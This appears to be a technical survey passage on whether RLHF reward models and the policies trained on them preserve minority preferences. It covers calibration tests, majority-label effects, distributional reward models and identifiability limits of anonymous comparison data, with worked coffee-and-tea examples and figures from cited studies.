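In these experiments, using entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, as a substitute for PM divergence would have ranked the methods in the wrong order. The conditional version matched the reward model's preferences better than ordinary RLHF, but its entropy was lower in every comparison. For Llama-2-7B, in the runs behind the 30% reduction, entropy was 0.79 under the conditional version and 1.05 under ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates the policy on answers above the threshold. Another possibility is that long answers contain more repetitive and predictable text.

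### Comparing answer classes

Most of these problems come from treating two strings of text as if they stood for two preferences, which the tester can avoid by comparing classes of answers. The tester writes prompts on which people reasonably differ, decides in advance which answers belong together, samples many answers from the policy, and sorts them. If 12 of 400 answers recommend tea, the policy share of tea is 3%. Long and short recommendations count equally, and because all wordings that recommend tea are counted together, the share estimates their combined probability. Rare classes need larger samples.

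If the aim is to find out what training did, the answers should be sampled from the policy's full distribution, without settings that exclude improbable tokens. A second set of samples, from the reference policy, provides a baseline. If another language model sorts the answers, a person should check some of its decisions, particularly on answers that recommend coffee but mention tea as an alternative.

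The reward model's side of the comparison is harder to measure, because the model scores individual answers rather than classes of answers. Adding up exp(reward) over all possible wordings would favour whichever drink has more ways to recommend it. One solution is to write matched pairs that differ only in the choice, such as "I would suggest coffee" and "I would suggest tea", and average the reward gap over a few dozen templates. These sentences may be simpler than anything the policy would write, so repeating the test with natural answers of similar length and quality is a useful check.

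With natural answers, it matters whether the gaps are averaged before or after they are converted to probabilities. Suppose the average gap is 0.85 in favour of coffee, but differences in style raise it by 2 for half the pairs and lower it by 2 for the other half. The Bradley–Terry probabilities are then about 95% and 24%, which average to 59%. Averaging the gaps first gives 70%. The 59% is how often the reward model would favour a coffee answer in such pairs. The relevant quantity here is its preference for coffee with style held constant, and 70% is closer to that.

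The target also depends on the scale of the rewards, which the usual accuracy test does not measure. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) shows that multiplying a reward model's scores by a positive number and adding a constant leaves its accuracy on pairs unchanged, because the same answer still wins each comparison. Doubling every reward, for example, turns a 70 to 30 preference into about 85 to 15. Raj tested a separate adjustment for each rater on PRISM, a dataset of ratings of model answers, grouped by rater. Accuracy was 68.3% with and without the adjustment, but the Bradley–Terry loss on new comparisons fell by 5.7%. Two equally accurate reward models can therefore imply different shares, so a report of a mismatch should say how the tester set the scale. Comparing a policy with those shares does not test whether they match people's preferences.

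The tester can plot the logarithm of the policy's odds against the reward gap, with one point per prompt. If the policy matches the reward model, the points lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 1. A steeper line means the policy exaggerates the reward model's preferences, and a flatter one means it reflects them only weakly. Points far above or below the line belong to prompts where something other than the reward gap determined the answers. Plotting the reference policy's odds for the same prompts shows whether those outliers existed before reinforcement learning. In the example with 99% coffee, the reward gap is 0.85 and the log odds are 4.6, so the point lies well above the line.

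Average PM divergence can still hide preference collapse on a few prompts. For example, a policy that matches its reward model perfectly on 95 prompts but completely drops a 30% minority on the other five has an average of 0.02. A second policy that gives that minority 15% instead of 30% on all 100 prompts has an average of 0.06. The second policy's average is three times as high, although only the first policy has any preference collapse.

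Xiao and colleagues report the distribution of results over prompts as well as the average, and the distribution lies closer to zero under their method. For detecting collapse, it would be more useful to report the proportion of prompts on which a class has, say, at least 20% in the reward model but less than 1% in the policy. Listing those prompts would also let readers judge whether they have anything in common.

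### How much of the reward signal reaches the policy

The closed-form optimum implies that a small β greatly magnifies reward differences. Measurements from training runs suggest that a policy can fall far short of this magnification. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) studied how an outsider might detect that a company had trained a model on customers' private documents. They planted an artificial preference in the training data and measured it first in the reward model and then in the policy.

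Simulated feedback favoured a distinctive pattern in answers, such as a string of capital letters, only when the question was about a document that contained a certain marker. When these examples made up 1% of the data, the marker raised the reward model's score for the pattern by 0.48 on a question-answering dataset and by 0.53 on a dataset of meeting summaries. In the trained policies, the marker raised the log probability of the pattern by about 0.08 and 0.12, respectively. Chen and colleagues divide the increases in log probability by the increases in reward score and conclude that 17% to 23% of the signal reached the policy.

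That percentage divides a change in log probability by a change in reward, so it depends on the reward model's scale and is not a general property of RLHF. It also understates the loss relative to the theoretical optimum. The two algorithms used KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.04, so at the optimum a reward difference of 0.48 would become a log probability difference of 48 or 12. The policies showed a difference of only 0.08. This comparison is rough, because the marker also changes the reference probabilities and the normalising sum.

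One likely reason is that a policy learns only from answers it produces. Chen and colleagues found that the algorithm had almost nothing to reward when a pattern was very rare, and they had to add an explicit instruction to get the model to produce the pattern often enough. Training also made only one pass through the data.

The signal was also weaker when the planted examples made up 0.5% of the data, and close to zero at 0.1%. It varied between training runs too. Some policies trained with the marked documents showed a strong effect, while others were indistinguishable from policies trained without them, so a single run is weak evidence about a method. The experiments used models of 1.5 to 2 billion parameters and an artificial preference for odd strings of characters, so the exact figures may not carry over to views about drinks or the minimum wage.

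The penalty may also act differently from what its formula suggests. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines how training software estimates the KL divergence from samples. An estimate that is correct on average can still push the policy in the wrong direction on average, depending on where it enters the calculation. If this happens, the value of β in a configuration file may not reflect how strongly the penalty acted, so the tester should estimate the penalty's effect from the measured log odds.

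Ranking accuracy is not a reliable guide to the policy either. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared reward models that adapt to individual users. They used reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged and adds the reward to its log probabilities at each token, rather than training policies by reinforcement learning. They then measured policy accuracy, which is how often the combined score ranked the user's preferred answer above the rejected one.

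On summaries of Reddit posts, the reward models' accuracy had little relation to policy accuracy. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.08 and 0.31. On PRISM it was between 0.17 and 0.29. (Raj attributes the first range to Pref-LaMP, a benchmark Rezk and colleagues introduce in the same paper, but it comes from the Reddit summaries.) One reward model with 77% accuracy produced a policy accuracy of only 50% to 55%, below the 62% to 65% of the language model with no reward. Another with 69% accuracy produced about 60%. However, the most accurate reward model that worked with this kind of decoding had 83% accuracy and produced a policy accuracy of 81%. The correlation on Reddit summaries is imprecise because it is based on only eight reward models.

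Pref-LaMP tests the text that a model writes. The model gives a research abstract a title, and the correct answer is the title its author chose. Rezk and colleagues found that reward models 20 points apart in accuracy led to titles of almost identical quality. Improving a reward model's ranking may therefore barely change the quality of the generated answers, though this benchmark does not measure minority shares.

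In one test, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the same small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, separately against different reward models, then ranks the reward models by how well the resulting policies perform. Using the same starting model makes it easier to trace differences between the policies to the reward models. To measure how well minority preferences survive, a researcher could similarly train one starting model against reward models that put tea at 10%, 30% and 50%, repeat each run with several random seeds, and record how often each policy recommends tea.

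## Does the reward model itself still hold the minority preference?

A policy that matches its reward model perfectly also reproduces the reward model's mistakes about what people prefer, and PM divergence cannot detect them. To find these mistakes, a tester needs pairs of answers that many people have judged. For each pair, the tester uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the reward gap into the probability that a person prefers the first answer, then checks whether it equals the share of people who chose that answer.

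Suppose 200 people compare "I would suggest coffee" with "I would suggest tea", and 60 of them choose tea. The reward model scores the coffee answer 3.1 and the tea answer 0.9. That gap of 2.2 implies that about 10% of people would choose tea, 20 percentage points below the observed 30%. A gap of 0.85 would match the observed share.

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewards under different prompts therefore have no guaranteed common scale. An answer about tea with a reward of 0.9 is not necessarily worse than a holiday suggestion with a reward of 1.4, so a tester cannot find neglected preferences by searching a dataset for low rewards.

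A 20-point error can have two causes. If every score gap is about 2.6 times too large, the reward model still separates contested pairs from agreed ones, and dividing all its scores by 2.6 would correct the error. But if the gaps are unrelated to how divided people are, no rescaling will recover the minority preference.

The usual calibration test can miss the second problem, because it groups pairs with similar predictions and compares each group's average prediction with its average vote. Suppose a reward model predicts that 30% of people prefer tea on one prompt and 30% prefer bullet points on another, when the actual shares are 5% and 55%. The votes average 30%, so the model passes, even though it treats a majority preference as a minority one. Testing each pair separately avoids this, but it requires repeated judgements of the same pair, and smaller minorities require more of them.

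### Tests against repeated judgements

Many preference datasets contain only one label per pair. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that an open reward model gave the higher score to the answer the labeler had rejected in 26% of the pairs in Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. The model may have been wrong about those pairs, but if people were split 74 to 26 on every pair, a reward model that predicted the split exactly would also disagree with 26% of the labels.

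Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, came closer to a direct test. They took 150 pairs of answers from six datasets and asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. They compared the average estimate with the probability implied by a popular open reward model based on DeBERTa-V3, a small language model. On the 44 pairs whose prompts had a single correct answer, the correlation was 0.80 and the average error was 16 percentage points. On the 106 pairs whose prompts allowed several good answers, the correlation was 0.57 and the average error was 26 points. For the 34 of these that came from datasets the reward model had not been trained on, the correlation was only 0.25.

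An error of 26 points is large enough to hide a 30% minority. However, the target was three people's guesses about a population, and nobody checked those guesses against a vote.

In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used two datasets of real judgements in which several annotators compared or rated each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested.

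Reward models were trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset and tested on 500 new pairs of answers. One HelpSteer2 model learned to predict the annotators' combined ratings. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice. The average difference was 1.34 on pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one answer and some the other, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators considered a tie. The model therefore scored pairs that sharply divided annotators much more like pairs they agreed on than like ties.

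Training a Bradley–Terry reward model on every annotator's label, instead of the majority's choice, made it less confident but no better at distinguishing contested pairs from agreed ones. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability it gave to the response it scored higher fell from 79% to 67%. But Zhang and colleagues report that the gaps between its scores for the two responses were still similar on contested and agreed pairs.

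They also measured how well a small reward gap identifies a contested pair, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5. Reward models that give each answer a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49, including two much larger models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and Nemotron (70 billion). Rescaling the rewards doesn't change AUROC, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain the low scores.

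The minority preferences in these datasets are mostly about style. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements the researchers examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, respectively. The results are good evidence that reward models fail to capture the preferences of people who like short answers, but weaker evidence that they fail to capture minority moral or political views.

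Replacing the reward model with a language model that judges answers does not avoid the problem. On MultiPref, such a judge picked a winner in 73.1% of agreed pairs and 73.8% of contested ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 64.6% of agreed pairs and 57.3% of contested ones, so it was only a little more cautious about contested pairs.

### What majority labels do

Developers often combine several annotators' votes into one majority label before training. If 30% of the annotators choose tea in every comparison with coffee, the labels will all favor coffee, and the reward model will have no evidence that anyone preferred tea.

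More recent reward models show the effect. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B reward models on MultiPref, once with majority labels and once with the proportion of votes for each answer. They tested both on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The model trained on vote proportions scored 0.236, while the one trained on majority labels scored 0.295, worse than always predicting 50%.

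The majority-label model did better on RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs are meant to have a clear winner. It had a Brier score of 0.194 and an accuracy of 75.9%, compared with 0.209 and 71.7% for the other model. A developer who chose between them on RewardBench alone would pick the model that was worse at predicting people's divided preferences.

Calibrating a model against majority labels can worsen its calibration against individual annotators' labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial classification task in which one group of examples had a 70 to 30 split between two labels. They applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one number to correct its confidence, and chose that number using majority labels. The calibration error against majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the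 error against individual annotators' labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The correction had pushed predictions for the examples with split labels towards certainty.

These models were classifiers, but the same thing would happen to a reward model, because the majority label is the same whether annotators split 70 to 30 on a pair or all agreed. Avoiding the mistake doesn't require many votes per example. In the paper's experiments on real and synthetic annotations, choosing the temperature from one randomly drawn vote per example worked as well as using the full distribution of votes. Individual votes preserve the split on average, even when each example has only one.

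### Whose opinions receive the highest rewards?

Another test compares reward models with opinion surveys, which have many respondents per question and record their demographics. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models this way. She had each model score every possible answer to a survey question, converted the scores to shares with the softmax function, and compared the shares with the answers of different demographic groups. The survey data came from OpinionQA, which contains 493 questions from American surveys and covers 60 groups, and from PRISM.

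The alignment measure runs from 0, for no match, to 1, for identical distributions. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the reward model. Alignment varied more between reward models than between demographic groups.

However, the scale of the rewards may explain much of this range. Suppose people split 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four answers. On the measure used for PRISM, a reward model that scored all four equally would get 0.80. A model that ranked them correctly but gave them 85, 10, 4 and 1% would get only 0.59, although it has learned more about people's preferences. A model that barely distinguishes the answers can therefore get a high alignment score.

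The ranking of groups within each reward model is more informative, since every group is compared against the same scores. On OpinionQA, the seven models largely agreed about which groups they matched best (average rank correlation 0.67). They agreed most on income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and hardly at all on citizenship (0.05). The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education. Adding text to the prompt to steer a reward model towards a particular group did not remove these differences.

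Elle argues that reward models with the same preference rankings will produce the same trained policy. This isn't true under a KL penalty, where the best policy depends on the size of each reward gap as well as the gap's direction. Her results show that reward models tend to favor the same groups, but not how often an answer with substantial support gets a share near zero, because the measure averages over all the questions.

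### What one reward function cannot represent

*MaxMin-RLHF* gives a theoretical account of what happens when groups with different preferences train the same reward model. With unlimited data, the fitted preference probability is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by how much each group contributes. The paper then proves a lower bound on the distance between the parameters of the shared reward model and those of a reward model fitted to one group alone:

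distance ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's weight, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is the maximum size of the features used to calculate the reward. The bound is larger for small and distinctive groups. A second bound shows that such a group also gets less reward, by its own standards, from the shared policy than from a policy trained for it alone.

What the paper calls an impossibility result doesn't prove that preferences collapse. If 70% of people always choose coffee and 30% always choose tea, a single reward gap of 0.85 represents the average split exactly. But the reward model loses the connection between choices. For instance, it cannot represent that the people who choose tea also want vegetarian recipes.

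With three or more answers, even the shares can be wrong. Suppose 55% of people rank coffee first, tea second and water last, while 45% rank tea first, water second and coffee last. If they compare every pair equally often and the data is unlimited, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0 for coffee, 0.53 for tea and −0.99 for water.

| Comparison | People | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
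| Coffee over tea | 55% | 37% |
| Coffee over water | 55% | 73% |
| Tea over water | 100% | 82% |

The reward model predicts that 27% of people prefer water to coffee, but the actual share is 45%. It also scores tea above coffee, although most people prefer coffee. The model has to fit three comparisons, but three rewards have only two independent differences between them, so it cannot match all three exactly.

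*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that Bradley–Terry rewards rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. Tea gets the highest reward because nobody ranks it last, which gives it the highest Borda count, 72.5%. An answer's reward therefore depends partly on which other answers it was compared with.

The same paper gives an example of a problem that no calibration test would detect. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from students, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 20% of the students want this information and the reward model predicts that 20% will prefer an answer that includes it, the model is perfectly calibrated. But its scores don't reflect that the information may decide whether those students can afford college,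 because a comparison records which answer someone chose and not how much the choice mattered to them.

Experiments on averaging are less conclusive than the theory. *MaxMin-RLHF* describes an experiment with film reviews in which a majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The trained model wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. But the majority hardly cared about length, so the averaged preferences should still have leaned slightly towards concise answers. The experiment reports only the final policy's behaviour, so the minority preference could have been lost in the reward model or during reinforcement learning.

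*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) examined the reward model alone. The researchers simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, who favoured concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model trained on all of them predicted 46.9% of new choices correctly. Sorting the feedback into three clusters and training a separate reward model on each raised accuracy to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

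These figures make the comparison look stronger than it is. The single model's accuracy of 46.9% is below chance, so it was a poor baseline. The separate models also had an advantage, because each prediction came from the model matched to the relevant preference. The paper calls one group the majority, but all three had the same number of raters, so the result cannot show what happens to an outnumbered group. The study used 971 comparisons on 20 prompts and a simple logistic regression as the reward model, with no policy training. It supports the modest conclusion that one set of rewards serves groups with conflicting preferences badly.

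### Reward models that output a distribution

A Bradley–Terry model gives a 50% probability both when everyone is indifferent and when half the people strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. Several newer reward models are designed to separate these cases by predicting a range of possible rewards for each answer.

*Distributional Preference Learning* predicts a distribution of scores for each response, either as a mean and a variance or as probabilities for a set of possible scores. The paper also measures the share of the variation in rewards that the text explains. A low share suggests that something missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity, is affecting the choices. In a test on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without labels showing which standard each annotator had used.

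Zhang and colleagues tested such models as detectors of contested pairs. They trained their own mean-and-variance model to predict the proportions of annotators who reported a strong preference, a slight preference or a tie. Another model predicted how many annotators would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5. An answer counted as divisive if this model predicted that it was likely to receive both 1s and 5s.

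| Reward model | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, trained as in *Distributional Preference Learning* | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained by Zhang and colleagues | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities of the five ratings | not tested | 0.648 |

All the distributional models were better than chance at telling contested pairs from uncontested ones, and the last two types lost little or no accuracy in predicting which answer people preferred. But even the best model would rank a contested pair above an uncontested one only about 65% of the time. That is good enough to help choose which pairs to show to more people, but not to replace those people's judgments.

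An ensemble instead uses several reward functions that each give a single score. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) calls an ensemble pairwise calibrated if the proportion of its functions that favour an answer equals the proportion of people who do. If 30% of people prefer tea to coffee, three out of ten equally weighted functions should score tea higher. In the example with three drinks, two functions with weights of 55% and 45% would reproduce all three comparisons exactly, which no single function can do.

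The paper proves that an ensemble can achieve an average error of ε with a number of functions proportional to 1/ε, so it need not grow with the population. It also proves that leaving out functions with extreme preferences reduces calibration only slightly, and that an ensemble can be learned from a limited number of comparisons. Each function represents a coherent point of view and can be used to train its own policy. Calibration is essential for detecting minorities because ten reward models trained on the same majority labels with different random seeds might also disagree, but their disagreement would reflect randomness in training.

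Models that predict a variance have a more basic problem, since Fang and colleagues show that comparisons alone cannot determine that variance. If the reward for coffee has a mean of 1, the reward for tea has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, coffee should win about 76% of the time. Multiplying the means and standard deviations by ten gives the same prediction. The multiplier could also differ from prompt to prompt, because no comparison links answers to different prompts. So a wider distribution on one prompt than on another doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree more about the first.

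The proposed solution adds two labels to each answer, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second. The only normal distribution that fits both probabilities has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

In the experiments, however, these extra labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges. The researchers converted each answer's score into yes-or-no labels at fixed cut-offs. These labels fix the scale mathematically, but they don't record disagreement between people. Results on human preferences were mixed. For models trained on HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, adding labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved the Brier score on PPE-P from 0.267 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model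 to 0.246. With MultiPref as the training data, the score was slightly worse, at 0.239 against 0.236.

Even a correct variance would not distinguish between mild disagreement and two opposed camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) uses a model that can produce a distribution of any shape. The model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a reward for the answer, as image generators turn noise into pictures. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 rewards, which may form one cluster or several.

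They compared the predicted ratings with the individual human ratings in HelpSteer2, which use a scale from 0 to 4. They measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the average distance was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness, the model beat the baseline on this measure but did slightly worse on the other two measures they reported.

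The model's distributions had separate clusters for 37.6% of answers when the human helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% when they differed by two or more, and 63.2% when an answer received both low and high ratings. Separate clusters are therefore more common when raters disagree, but there are many false alarms, where the model produces separate clusters even though the ratings are close. In this dataset, 43% of all answers had ratings at least two points apart, and the share rises only to about 53% among answers with separate clusters.

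### What a wide or two-peaked distribution proves

A wide distribution is a reason to collect more judgements, but it doesn't establish that a minority exists. *Distributional Preference Learning* lists several kinds of hidden context that could widen the distribution, including inconsistent choices by the same person and annotators following different instructions. Comparison data may not be enough to tell these apart. The model may also be uncertain because its training data contained few similar answers.

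Two peaks are more suggestive, but they can still mislead, because the distribution for one answer doesn't show how the same people rated the other. Suppose half the raters are lenient and give both coffee and tea a 4, while the other half are strict and give both a 1. The ratings for each drink have two sharp peaks, although nobody prefers either drink. Now suppose half the raters give coffee a 4 and tea a 1, and the other half do the reverse. The two distributions are the same as before, but everyone has a strong preference. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs to know which ratings came from the same person or ask people to compare the drinks directly.

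A narrow distribution doesn't prove that people agree. If the training data left out the minority who chose tea, the model may confidently give coffee a high reward and tea a low one.

Even when the distribution correctly represents a minority, the policy may not learn that minority's preference. Standard reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, and the obvious choice is the mean, which discards the shape of the distribution. Wang and colleagues also tried ranking candidate answers by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, which slightly improved their benchmark results. But this penalises answers that divide people. If 30% of people rate an answer 4 and the other 70% rate it 0, its mean is 1.2 and adjusted score 0.47. A bland answer that everyone rates 1 would have a lower mean but a higher adjusted score, so the policy would learn to give that one.

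## Can comparison data reveal a minority preference at all?

Testing a reward model against people's votes only makes sense if it is clear what the votes mean. Suppose a million people each compare "I would suggest coffee" with "I would suggest tea" once, nobody records who gave which answer, and 30% choose tea. At least three different populations could produce this result:

- In a settled population, 70% of people always choose coffee and 30% always choose tea.
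- In a changeable population, everyone chooses tea 30% of the time, depending on their mood.
- In an indifferent population, 40% always choose coffee and 60% have no preference. The form makes them choose anyway, so half of them pick tea at random.

Only the settled population contains a minority of tea drinkers.

A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. The share of people who prefer tea is not identifiable from anonymous single votes.

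### Why more votes do not help

In all three populations, a randomly chosen person has a 30% chance of voting for tea. Since different people vote independently, any sequence of votes is equally likely in all three, so the votes can't help a tester tell which population they came from.

Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a limit on every possible test. Suppose a test must classify a population as settled or changeable. The votes have the same distribution in both cases, so the test returns "settled" equally often in both. If it does so 80% of the time, it misclassifies 20% of settled populations and 80% of changeable ones. The two error rates always add to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more, however many votes there are. The same limit applies to reward models that predict a distribution of rewards if they learn from the same votes.

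The paper also works out exactly what anonymous votes leave open. Score a preference for coffee as +1, a preference for tea as −1 and no preference as 0. Each person has an average score m, which is what their scores would average over many askings, and a probability a of having no preference. Three numbers then summarise the population:

- μ is the average of m, and measures which way people lean overall.
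- τ is the variance of m between people, and measures stable disagreement.
- α is the average of a, and measures how often people have no preference.

The votes determine μ, because the share of votes for coffee is (1 + μ)/2. If 70% of votes are for coffee, μ is 0.4. But τ and α can take any non-negative values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

When μ is 0.4, α can take any value up to 0.6, and τ can take any value up to 0.84 − α. The settled population has τ = 0.84 and α = 0, the changeable population has τ = 0 and α = 0, and the indifferent population has τ = 0.24 and α = 0.6.

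Both limits follow from |m| ≤ 1 − a, which holds because someone who has no preference with probability a can have an average score of at most 1 − a in either direction. Averaging this inequality over everyone gives the limit on α. Because m lies between −1 and 1, m² is never larger than |m|, so the average of m² is also at most 1 − α. That average equals τ + μ², which gives the limit on τ.

To show that every combination within these limits is possible, Saravanan and colleagues construct two populations with the same μ and α. In one, everyone is identical, so τ is zero. The other contains only people who always choose coffee, always choose tea or never have a preference, and its τ is as large as the limit allows. Mixing the two populations in different proportions gives every value of τ in between.

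### Asking twice and allowing "no preference"

A tester can learn more by asking the same person the same question again, or by letting people say they have no preference. The table shows what each change would reveal.

| Population | Votes for tea | People who change their answer when asked again | Coffee / tea / no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 30% | 0% | 70 / 30 / 0% |
| Changeable | 30% | 42% | 70 / 30 / 0% |
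| Indifferent | 30% | 30% | 40 / 0 / 60% |

Repeated questions determine τ:

τ = 2 × (how often two different people disagree − how often one person gives two different answers)

This works because the product of one person's two answers, each scored +1 or −1, averages m². Averaging m² over everyone and subtracting μ² gives the variance τ. For example, when 30% of votes are for tea, two different people disagree 42% of the time. If people change their own answers only 10% of the time, τ is 0.64, about three-quarters of the maximum of 0.84, so most of the disagreement is stable.

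The share of people who choose "no preference" gives α directly. But neither this option nor asking twice is enough alone. The option does not distinguish the settled population from the changeable one, and asking twice does not distinguish people who don't care from people who actually want tea half the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the two together determine μ, τ and α.

They tested this in simulations where the right response to disagreement was either to average it away as noise, to personalise the answers, or to ask further questions, depending on the case. A rule based only on anonymous votes picked the right response about as often as chance, while a rule that also used repeated comparisons and the "no preference" option picked it reliably. The simulated people followed the theory's assumptions exactly, so the results confirm the mathematics but do not show that real people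 behave this way.

The share of votes for tea, the share of "no preference" answers and the share of people who change their answer when asked again may not be enough to show how many people prefer tea. Suppose that nobody answers "no preference", 30% of votes are for tea and 30% of people change their answer. It could be that 40% of people always choose coffee and 60% choose each drink half the time, so nobody leans towards tea. Or 11% could always choose tea while everyone else chooses coffee 79% of the time. Two answers per person determine the average and variance of people's preferences, but not the whole distribution. A third answer would distinguish these two cases, because about 12% of people would choose tea all three times in the second case, compared with 7.5% in the first.

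### How strongly people prefer an answer

Anonymous comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide people into types with different rewards, and aim for a policy that favours answers with a high average reward across everyone. They prove that anonymous comparisons cannot determine even which answer has the higher average reward. This holds for any preference model in which choice probabilities change continuously with rewards, as long as there are at least two types and two answers.

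This happens because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Suppose 80% of people prefer coffee by a reward gap of 1.95, so they choose it 87.5% of the time. The other 20% strongly prefer tea. If their gap is 5, the average reward is 0.56 higher for coffee. If it is 10, the average is 0.44 higher for tea. But coffee gets 70.2% of the votes in the first case and 70.0% in the second, and a tiny change to the majority's rewards would make the votes identical. The Pell Grant example had the same problem, because the votes did not reflect how much the information mattered to low-income students.

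A less ambitious goal is to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people and use this variance to correct the training objective. Shirali and colleagues prove that M-estimators, a class that covers most practical learning methods, cannot consistently estimate it from anonymous data either. Linking pairs of votes by the same person makes an approximate correction possible. The correction uses the chance that one person chooses tea twice minus the square of tea's overall share, which is 0.21 for the settled population and 0 for the changeable one. This difference contains the same information that determines τ, on a different scale.

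The method trains a model to predict one person's answers to two different questions, then applies the model to two copies of the same question, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. A dataset that records which annotator gave each answer could therefore be enough, if the model's predictions are also accurate for identical questions.

Training on anonymous votes may reduce a reward model's accuracy only slightly in some settings. In one experiment, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of people, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, and trained reward models from Llama-3-8B. The model trained on anonymous votes agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. A model trained on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%. But the simulated people differed only in the length they preferred, which is much simpler than a disagreement about politics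 or religion.

### Choosing among three answers

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, instead propose adding a third answer, so that each person picks a favourite from three. They assume that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as strength and sweetness, and that the weights differ from person to person.

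Under this assumption, people with exactly opposite weights cancel out in every paired comparison. If one of them has a 90% chance of choosing coffee, the other has a 10% chance, and together they average 50%. Suppose 70% of people have one set of weights and 30% have the opposite set. The minority cancels an equal number of people in the majority, so the votes are the same as if 40% had the majority's weights and 60% had no preference. This is true of every pair of answers, so asking about more pairs does not help if each person votes only once.

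Three-way choices can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one, even when paired comparisons can't. Suppose half of a population likes strong tea and half likes weak tea. Score weak tea −1, medium 0 and strong 1, and give the strong-tea drinkers a weight of 2 on strength and the weak-tea drinkers −2. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, as it would if nobody cared about strength. But with all three on offer, about 44% choose weak tea, 12% medium and 44% strong, while indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. Few people choose medium tea because it is hardly anyone's favourite, which the paired comparisons don't show.

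Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem from econometrics, by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which proves that choices among three or more options determine the full distribution of weights. One choice per person is enough, if there are unlimited people. The theorem has several conditions:

- Each person's choices follow the multi-answer version of the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards that are linear in the features.
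- The distribution of weights does not have extremely heavy tails. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
- The answers vary enough along every feature.
- The answers a person sees do not depend on that person's tastes.

This result depends largely on the assumption about how people choose. Without it, the 44, 12 and 44% could also come from a changeable population in which everyone picks weak, medium or strong tea with those probabilities. The model excludes that population because one set of weights on strength cannot produce this pattern. A tester who doubts the model would still need to ask the same people repeatedly.

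A tester can use paired comparisons to determine the weight a person gives each feature, but must know the person's choice probability for at least as many sufficiently different pairs as there are features. A reward model may use thousands of features, which makes this impractical.

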